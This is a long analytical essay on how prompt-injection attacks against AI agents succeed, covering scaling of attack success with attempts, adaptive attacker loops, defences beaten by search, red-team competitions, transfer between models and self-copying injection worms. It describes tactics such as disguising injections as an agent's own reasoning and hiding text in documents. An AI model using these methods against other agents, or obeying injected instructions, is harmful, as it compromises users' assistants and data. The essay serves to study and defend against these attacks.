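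Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar or better performance on every prompt injection evaluation that the company reports, but notes that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A general claim of improvement could mean that fewer attempts succeed, that fewer scenarios can be broken, or both, and only a drop in breakable scenarios would do much to stop an attacker with hundreds of attempts.

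### The shape of the curve

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) offers a theory of how the chance that at least one of k responses to a harmful request is unsafe changes as k grows. The paper uses "prompt injection" to mean text added to the request to weaken the model's refusal. The user is the one asking for the harmful answer, however, so these are jailbreaks, not attacks by a third party.

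In their model, each prompt has its own fixed chance s of getting a safe response, so k independent responses are all safe with probability s^k. Averaging s^k over all the prompts gives the share that remain unbroken after k samples. When k is large, nearly all of these are prompts with s close to its highest value, so the long-run shape of the curve depends almost entirely on the prompts that are hardest to break.

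If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the unbroken share follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to k^(−ν). The exponent ν is smaller when more of the prompts are nearly immune. For example, if the values of s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 99. Applying the simple formula to the average success rate of 50% would predict that only 0.1% remain unbroken after ten attempts.

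In this example ν is 1, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many prompts unbroken. If ν were 0.5, the same increase would leave about a third as many. The success rate still approaches 100%, but each further step towards it takes many times more attempts than the one before.

The curve changes if even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of an unsafe response. The unbroken share is then proportional to k^(−ν) × e^(−μk), where e^(−μ) is the highest value of s. The exponential factor eventually dominates, a change that Halder and colleagues call a polynomial–exponential crossover. If every prompt had at least a 5% chance of an unsafe response on each attempt, for example, fewer than 0.6% could remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

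A third possibility is that some prompts are completely immune. In the same mathematics, ν and μ are then both zero, and the curve levels off below 100%. This happens for agents B and C, and Feng and colleagues also found it in their analysis of jailbreaks.

Halder and colleagues tested the theory on Llama and OLMo models, using standard sets of harmful requests and a separate model to judge the answers. Without added attack text, success grew at the slow, polynomial pace. They then added text generated by two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoDAN. For the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the unbroken share fell much faster, in line with an exponential term. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed roughly a power law even under attack. A strong enough attack can therefore raise the success rate on the first attempt and also remove the nearly immune cases that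 slow a persistent attacker down.

The same mathematics applies to prompt injection, with scenarios in place of prompts and compromises in place of unsafe responses, because it requires only a set of cases with different chances of failure. The measured exponents do not apply, because they depend on the models and the harmful requests, and because an injected agent has to carry out an action, sometimes over several steps, while a jailbroken model only has to produce text.

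Someone attempting a jailbreak can ask for another response straight away and read it, but someone who plants an injection has to wait for the agent to read it and may never see what happened. The theory assumes that each case's chance of failure stays the same across attempts, which is not true for an attacker like Shade.

Developers publish too few points on each curve to show whether the success rate is still rising slowly or has stopped rising. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, which leaves 21.4% unbroken. If those scenarios are immune, another 1,800 attempts won't break any of them. If the curve follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the extra attempts will reduce the unbroken share to about 7%.

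## Attackers that learn from failed attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that the success rate is the same on every attempt, but an adaptive attacker such as Shade, the automated tool in Anthropic's tests, can raise it from one attempt to the next.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success is then 43% within ten attempts and 90% within 20. If the chance per attempt stayed at 1%, those figures would be 9.6% and 18%.

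Those numbers are invented, and a real attacker may learn much less. A run of failures also suggests that the scenario is hard to attack. Whether learning outweighs that difficulty depends on the attacker, the agent and the kind of feedback the attacker gets.

### Propose, test, score and revise

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most successful adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, puts each one where the agent will read it, and scores what the agent does. The attacker then revises the most promising candidates and starts again.

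People run this loop by trial and error. A program can run it by giving a language model the earlier candidates, the agent's responses and the scores, and asking for new variants. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the attacking model after each round so that it writes better attacks. Gradient-based methods use the target model's weights to calculate which token substitutions would make the attacker's desired output more likely.

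The score has to distinguish between failures, because if it records only success or failure, nearly every early candidate gets a zero and the attacker can't tell which ones came close. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and used the agent's output as further feedback. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used a more mechanical score in a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). An attempt earned 40% of the marks if the agent called the right tool, and the rest depended on how closely the details of the call matched what the attacker wanted.

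*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop of this kind with some of its parts removed. It used 120 cases in which the attacker wanted Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to take a directly harmful action. A plain instruction never worked, but revising it after each failure raised the success rate to 18%. Better disguised texts succeeded 24% of the time without revision and 67% with it, after an average of two or three revisions. Some of the gain from revision may have come from having more attempts, not from learning.

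In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by holding the number of attempts equal. One attacker made a set number of independent attempts on a GPT-5-series model. The other attacker, built on the same model as the first, made its attempts in sequence and could see the results of earlier ones. Both succeeded more often with more attempts, but the attacker that could see its failures did better for the same number of attempts, and its lead was larger when that number was high. The test used direct injections, and the attackers ran on an ordinary model following instructions, with no special training in attack.

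### Access, feedback and a budget

An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never see the result, so they can't learn from failed attempts on the victim. They need another system to practise on, such as their own account with the same product or a simulation built around a similar model.

An attacker may test hundreds of injections in private and send the victim only the one that worked best. The victim then faces only a few attempts, each with a high chance of success, and nobody on the victim's side sees the earlier failures.

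OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post published alongside the paper in July, describes such an attack on an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. Customers write to the agent in a workplace chat, and it sets prices and orders stock. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, is a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a simulation in which to refine its attacks. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

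The simulation closely mirrored the real system, and a rougher substitute may be of little use to an attacker. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tried them on other models (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). The injections still worked fairly often on larger Qwen models, but they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

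Better information makes the search more effective. In one set of tests, Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read the target's private reasoning, which developers normally hide from outsiders. The target was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model, and the attacker was the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, but in 92 when the attacker could read it.

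Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On a Llama model, their attack search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

An attacker's budget is the number of queries they can make. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 in each scenario, and Kurakin and colleagues allowed 320. A determined individual could make that many. Hofer and colleagues ran a search that only needed to query the target, and it took about 36 minutes. A provider may notice an account that sends hundreds of similar attacks, but it can't watch someone who practises on an open model or a private simulation.

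### Near-zero rates that did not last

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing with a fixed set of attacks or an automated attack not tailored to the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

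The table shows how seven of these defences performed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which ordinary software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is the search with up to 800 queries per scenario. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and the next four entries are detectors.

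| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
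| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template made GPT-5 Mini appear immune, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios when the model had no defence. The template was similarly misleading for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on known attacks to resist injections. The success rate was 5% with the template and 96% with the search.

PIGuard offered some protection, limiting the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Results on GPT-5 Mini varied more between defences, though some of that variation may be chance because the search was run only once in each scenario.

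Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

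Most submissions in the competition failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode when it had no defence, and 0.4% worked when MELON was in place. MELON had cut the attack success rate, the usual measure, by more than 95%, but participants still got through.

Nasr and colleagues did not establish how difficult these attacks would be for a real outsider. They tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, and they gave the search information that a stranger might lack, such as the detectors' confidence scores. They also left out systems that plan their tool calls before reading any outside text, because injections were bound to fail against those systems in most of the scenarios. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

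### Attempts before the first success

When the search succeeded, it was often quick. Without a defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. With the seven defences, the median for GPT-5 Mini ranged from 38 to 110. These figures exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing with human attackers. In its public challenge, 839 participants sent more than 460,000 hostile emails to a simulated email assistant. A participant won a level if the assistant retrieved the email, the detector missed it, and the assistant sent an email with the right contents to the right address. Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but after every submission they learned which of these stages the email had passed. They also knew which defences they faced.

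One detector was a text classifier that looked for signs of an injection in the email's wording. Another, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal activity before and after it read the email, to see whether it had drifted from the user's task. The third was a language model that the organisers had instructed to act as a judge. The averages below come from the challenge's first phase. The last column is for its most complex level, with the more resistant of the challenge's two models.

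| Detector | Average submissions before a team's first success | Spread (±) | Share of teams that eventually succeeded at the most complex level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 88.9 | 426.2 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159.3 | 518.5 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506.2 | 948.5 | 32% |

The averages make the judge look almost six times as hard to beat as the classifier, but they cover only the teams that succeeded. Two-thirds of the teams that faced the judge at the most complex level never got past it, and including their failures would raise its average. The true difference between the detectors may therefore be larger.

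The averages are also a poor guide to a typical team. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would roughly equal the average. For the classifier, it is nearly five times the average. Many teams must have succeeded after a handful of submissions while a few needed hundreds or thousands, either because the teams differed in skill or because some had already found a good strategy elsewhere.

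Teams seem to have carried strategies from one level to the next. Against the classifier, the average was 157 submissions at level 1 and 49 at level 2, although level 2 had a longer inbox and was not obviously easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the share of successful submissions partly reflects where teams experimented. Fewer than 1% of all submissions in the first phase succeeded, a rate that combines teams' failures while they were still learning with their later successes.

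Adaptive attackers don't always succeed. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the detectors, added a filter against attacks from the first phase, and rewrote the system prompt. Participants made another 91,000 submissions across all the levels, and none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, when all the defences were active. The organisers changed so much at once that the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

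### Stronger attackers

The attacker in many of these tests is a language model, so attacks can improve whenever models do. GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train such an attacker. It learned by self-play, meaning that it and a group of defending models trained against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their own task. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on the same stage of training for its recent GPT-5 models.

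OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a replica of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate, so 13% may not be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. The ability to query the target explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human participants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, but did much better when it could try its attacks on GPT-5.1 first.

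Kurakin and colleagues used a group of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, instead of a single attacking model. Each agent can test 20 candidate attacks, for a total of 320 queries per scenario, and the agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. The target actions are harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model log health measurements.

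Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether a model obeys instructions in outside text at all. A model that had fallen for an injection might still refuse an obviously dangerous action, which would hide the weakness. The results may therefore overstate how easily the same attackers could cause harm, although the researchers point out that an attacker might combine several innocent-looking steps into a harmful action. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models.

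The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the group found a working injection.

| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
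| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Argon was by far the most resistant target. None of the three weaker Gemini attackers succeeded against it in any scenario within 150 queries, so a test with only one of them would have found no successful attacks. When the attackers also ran on Argon, it resisted them in 87% of scenarios for 150 queries and in 66% for the full 320.

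Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, each broke about 3% of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. This rate may better reflect what outsiders can do today than the result for Argon against itself, because Kurakin and colleagues ran the Gemini attackers without the safety classifiers that normally screen their output.

Success kept rising with more queries, whereas it leveled off in Anthropic's tests. If each scenario had a fixed chance of success per query, breaking 13% of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries would imply breaking at most 26% within 320. The attackers broke 34%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives a maximum of 90%, and the attackers broke 90%. The excess for Argon could be chance, since there were only 100 scenarios. But later queries seem to have been at least as productive as earlier ones, even though the easiest scenarios had already been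 broken. We would expect this if the attackers were learning.

The attackers also learned from one scenario to the next, as the group could draw on a list of strategies that had worked before. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list. The group broke 65 scenarios within 150 queries when the list stayed empty, and 95 when the group could add each new strategy that succeeded. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, the number rose from 9 to 39. Many tests treat each scenario as a fresh start, so they can understate what an experienced attacker would achieve.

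Hofer and colleagues also found that the success rate depended on the attacking model. They searched for injections that would work across many tasks. Attempts on GPT-5 succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5 Mini wrote the candidate injections and 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them.

### Searches that get stuck

Other results from Hofer and colleagues are more encouraging for defenders. Gradient-based attacks, which had worked well for jailbreaks, did poorly. Those developed on small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. Even on a small model whose weights the attacker could use, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

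The search by a language model did better, but its success rate on GPT-5 was still only about 5% per attempt. Over four separate searches, however, it succeeded at least once in up to 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

Poor feedback may have limited the search. When the scoring model classified an attack on GPT-5 as successful, it was right only 29% of the time, so the search could settle on a text that did not work. The attacking model also sometimes refused to write an injection, or wrote one that included a warning to the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues think a better scoring model could make the attacks substantially more effective, so the 5% success rate depends on this particular search as much as on GPT-5.

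Kurakin and colleagues write that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce little variety. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders at once made the attacker look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

If an attack program uses only one trick, making hundreds of attempts is little better than sending the same message hundreds of times. The program is also a poor test, because a model that has learned to recognise the trick will score well even if it has other weaknesses. A developer's report that a model withstood an adaptive attacker is therefore stronger evidence if the attacker tried many different strategies and did well against other models.

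Defences outside the model can also stop many of the attacks a search finds. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service, with its usual defences on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their method succeeded in six within 25 queries, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. In the main test, without outside defences, attacks on the same model had succeeded in nearly every scenario. But that test also used different tasks and far more queries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the defences.

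### Training on the same attacks

A developer can run the search before an attacker does and train its model on the results, as OpenAI did for the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, and it had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train previous models. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of ordinary capabilities.

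An early version of GPT-Red learned to disguise an injection as the target's own reasoning, and the target often treated it as such. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, so in effect GPT-Red found the weakness early enough for OpenAI to repair most of it.

The 0.05% success rate covers only direct injections, so it does not apply to injections in the emails and web pages that agents read. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and plant indirect injections in the competition's scenarios, its success rate was just under 4%. That test excluded the safeguards OpenAI adds around the model.

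Wallace and colleagues also kept some of the strongest attacks, and some entire types of task, out of training to test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than its training examples. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these groups. Some of the recorded failures were grading errors, and the attacks had already worked against other models. Even so, GPT-5.6 had improved on tasks it had never trained on, which memorising particular attacks would not explain.

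Developers have advantages over attackers. They can search for attacks with more computing power than most attackers have, examine the internals of their own models, and keep their best attacking programs private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But a released model does not become more resistant until its developer updates it, and in the meantime outsiders can attack it with any newer model they can get.

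## One working attack against many users

People who use the same assistant have different inboxes and give it different tasks, but they rely on the same weights, the same safety training and usually the same detectors. An injection that works against one user is therefore more likely than an average injection to work against another.

### A thousand victims on average

Suppose an attacker sends one hostile email to a million people, and every recipient's assistant reads it. In the independent case, each assistant has a 0.1% chance of compromise, whatever happens to the others. In the shared case, there is a 0.1% chance that the email exploits a weakness in the shared model and compromises all million assistants. Otherwise it compromises none. In both cases, each recipient's risk is 0.1% and the expected number of victims is 1,000.

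| | Independent case | Shared case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 31,600 |
| Chance of no victims | practically zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 10,000 victims | practically zero | 0.1% |

In the independent case, a provider with enough staff to help 1,200 victims could handle almost any mailing. In the shared case, 999 mailings in 1,000 would produce no victims, and the other would produce a million, far more than the staff could help. A run of mailings without victims is also less reassuring in the shared case, because there is a 90% chance that 100 different mailings in a row produce none.

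Attackers would also plan differently in the two cases. In the independent case, they get more victims by emailing more people. In the shared case, their chance of any success depends on how many different texts they try, and 693 unrelated texts give a 50% chance that at least one works on everybody.

Real services fall somewhere between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between any two recipients' outcomes, which is 0 in the independent case and 1 in the shared case. For n recipients who each have a chance p of compromise:

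standard deviation of the number of victims = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a million recipients, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the number of victims from 32 to about 3,200, three times the average. So even a slight tendency for assistants to fail together makes the expected number of victims a poor forecast for any one mailing.

### The Gray Swan competition

The best public evidence on whether attacks carry over from one system to another comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 with several model developers and government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of roughly 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 3.2% succeeded.

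Participants chose a scenario and an anonymized model, then wrote the text for one slot in an email, file or web page. They saw how the agent responded and could revise the text as often as they liked before submitting an attempt for judging. The success rates count every attempt, including the roughly 204,000 that participants didn't submit.

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) concludes that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. But a participant who had found one working text could add to the count by adapting it to the next scenario. Several models' totals rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. Steady growth in successes therefore doesn't show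 that attacks would eventually succeed in every scenario.

In about 12,000 attempts, participants succeeded about 60 times against even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The same number of successes would have broken about 30 scenarios if participants had spread their attempts evenly and every scenario had been equally easy. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as in Anthropic's own tests, although this may be partly because some scenarios interested participants more than others.

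These rates are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a stranger would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. The organisers asked providers to switch off their outer filters, and they ran ten of the 13 models without extended reasoning. The 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

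Developers have since replaced most of the models. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection. Attack success rates vary about as widely among the newer models as they did among the old ones. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

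### Rerunning the attacks that worked

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model, task or user other than the one it was developed on. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks, with at most nine from any pairing of model and scenario, and ran each once on each of the 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
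|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, usually worked on weaker models, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on robust ones. This is partly because weak models are vulnerable to most attacks. But the attacks on Opus 4.5 must also have been better, because at least 44% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself among the most robust models, compared with 1% of the attacks that had beaten Qwen. There were only 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5, so each of their transfer rates could be off by about 15 percentage points.

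CAISI, the US government centre that took part in the research, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that some attacks exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry with a different set of web tasks. When an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models were also hijacked on that task 82.5% of the time on average.

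An attacker who wants to reach users of many products would therefore do best to practise on the most robust model, which may not be the newest or largest. In *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks succeeded on GPT-5, but 8.4% succeeded on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Other attacks barely transfer. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested malicious tool descriptions on simulated coding agents and switched the model inside each agent. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, but one that had worked 85% of the time on a simulated version of GitHub's Copilot dropped to nearly zero when the model changed. Its wording had depended on how one model processed Copilot's unusually cramped list of tools. A model upgrade can therefore stop an attack from working, at least until someone rewrites it.

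For users of a single product, whether an attack works again on the same model matters more than whether it transfers to other models. An attack that had succeeded once on a Claude or GPT model in the competition worked again at least half the time, although a new attempt on Opus 4.5 had only a 0.5% chance. If a text has a 0.5% chance on average of compromising an assistant, but a 50% chance once it has worked on another user's assistant, the correlation between the two outcomes is (0.5 − 0.005) ÷ (1 − 0.005), or about 0.5. If each text were then mailed to a million people, most texts would compromise hardly anyone, and a few would compromise around half of the recipients.

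That estimate assumes that everyone's assistant is doing the same task with the same surrounding text, as in the reruns. Real users' tasks vary, so an attack on all of them also has to work across tasks. One template in the competition, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, came close. Versions of it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But participants changed a few words or a sentence for each scenario, and the 63 successful versions can have covered at most a third of the 189 pairings of those scenarios and models. Hofer and colleagues avoided such edits by optimising one text across many tasks, and the resulting attacks worked on tasks not used in the search.

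An attacking model's skill can transfer to new tasks even when a particular attack text does not. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacking models trained on software tasks from one benchmark then succeeded on banking, travel and office tasks from another, where the same model without the training never did. An attacker with such a model could write a separate text for each kind of user, and the victims' outcomes would still be linked, because every text would come from one attacking model that had learned the target model's weaknesses.

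### Time until a fix

A shared model also helps the defender, who can protect every user with one update. If an attack claims victims at a steady pace:

total victims = new victims per day × days until a fix takes effect

Suppose a text compromises half of the assistants that read it, and the attacker reaches 2,000 assistants a day. A fix within one day limits the attack to 1,000 victims, while a fix after 30 days leaves 30,000. An attacker who reaches only 20 assistants a day needs 100 days to compromise 1,000, but the attack may well go unfixed for that long because ten victims a day are much easier to overlook. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply, so its victims would have had little to report.

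Developers can act before there are any victims, as OpenAI did when it updated the Atlas browser agent after its own testing. They can also use attacks that outsiders discover. Gray Swan gave each developer the competition's attacks on that developer's models, and Wallace and colleagues used human attacks from the competition to test GPT-5.6.

Fixes can also be slow and easy to get around. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot halve the financial figures in a report it was drafting. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* gives the sequence of events in 2026:

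- On 6 March, Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft.
- In early April, Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature. His original wording stopped working, but a reworded version got through.
- On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy had broken that fix by the next day.
- On 28 July, after 144 days, he published a description of the attack without its exact wording.

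Copilot had 30 million paid seats at the time, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, though not all customers would have used it to draft Word documents. Neither account mentions any real victims.

Microsoft's first fix blocked one wording of the attack but left the underlying weakness in place. If a provider takes T days to fix each version of an attack, and the attacker takes g days to find the next version, users are exposed for T ÷ (T + g) of the time. About 100 days passed between Microsoft's two fixes, and Måløy needed a day to break the second. At that pace, users would be exposed 99% of the time. If the provider instead took one day to fix each version and the attacker took 100 days to find the next, users would be exposed 1% of the time.

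A fix does not always protect every customer. Måløy found another flaw, which let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers at once. But Microsoft's fix for a flaw in Outlook works only if the customer has enabled a setting that marks emails from outside the organisation.

### Attacks that copy themselves

Måløy's injection also told Copilot to copy the hidden text into the new document. Anyone who later used that document as source material could pass the injection on, even after the original file was gone. Willison (2026) noted that hidden white text was already familiar, but that this was the first example he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

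When attacks copy themselves, the number of new victims per day can grow without any further work by the attacker. Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For an injection that spreads by email:

reproduction number = messages sent per compromise × success rate

At a success rate of 1%, an assistant that sends the injection to 50 others causes 0.5 new compromises on average. A hundred compromised assistants lead to 50 more, then 25, then about 12, and the spread dies out after about 200 in total. If each assistant sends 200 messages instead, it causes 2 new compromises on average (a reproduction number of 2). A hundred then lead to 200, then 400, then 800, and the growth continues until most messages reach assistants that are already compromised or people who have no assistant.

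When the reproduction number R is below 1, the expected total number of compromises is the starting number divided by 1 − R. Suppose each compromised assistant sends 200 messages, and a better defence reduces the success rate from 1% to 0.4%. R falls from 2 to 0.8, and a hundred initial compromises lead to about 500 in total instead of a growing epidemic. The same improvement would reduce the number of victims of an ordinary mailing by 60%, but when the attack spreads from user to user, it can mean that hardly any users are compromised instead of most of them.

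Even when R is 2, a spread that starts from a single compromised assistant still has about a one in five chance of dying out by luck, usually within the first few rounds.

Only messages that another assistant reads count towards R. If one recipient in ten has a suitable assistant, 200 messages produce 20 attempts, and a 1% success rate gives an R of 0.2. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler predicts that AI will be reading many people's emails and texts by early 2027, and he thinks attackers are waiting until then. If every recipient had a suitable assistant, R would rise from 0.2 to 2 with no change in the model.

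Repairing compromised assistants sooner lowers R because each one sends fewer messages. An assistant that sends 20 messages a day, each with a 1% chance of success, compromises one more assistant every five days on average. If the provider finds and repairs compromised assistants in less than five days on average, the spread shrinks.

The success rate in the formula is that of the particular text that is spreading. An average of 1% over many texts may include a few that work half the time, as the competition's reruns suggest. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the target will send one of those. If each compromise leads to 50 messages, such a text has a reproduction number of 25. To stop it, the defence would have to push its success rate below 2%, however low the average over other texts is.

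Researchers have shown that injections can copy themselves, but mostly in artificial settings. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes an early example called Morris II, which spread through simulated email assistants without any action by their users. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, later found the technique during its own search. In one test, an agent answering an email copied the whole hostile message into its reply. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and that its published examples show one agent copying the text but no spread from agent to agent.

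*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did demonstrate chains in which one compromised agent passed the attack to the next. The tests took place on an isolated network and used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, with more than 40,000 active copies. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of the attacks succeeded. At that rate, a compromised agent that sent the attack to two others would compromise more than one of them on average, so R would exceed 1. But a trial could include several follow-up messages, so the success rate for a single message is lower. The chains reached at most five agents in a row, mainly because the models garbled the text as they repeated it.

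Running the agent in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues also examined public OpenClaw configurations and found none with the necessary controls switched on. OpenClaw has no central provider that could switch them on for everyone, so each owner would have to do it.

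## How often agents meet hostile text

The argument that small success rates add up also depends on agents facing many attempts. Agents read a lot of text, but only hostile text creates risk. The best public counts of hostile documents cover web pages.

### Scans of the public web

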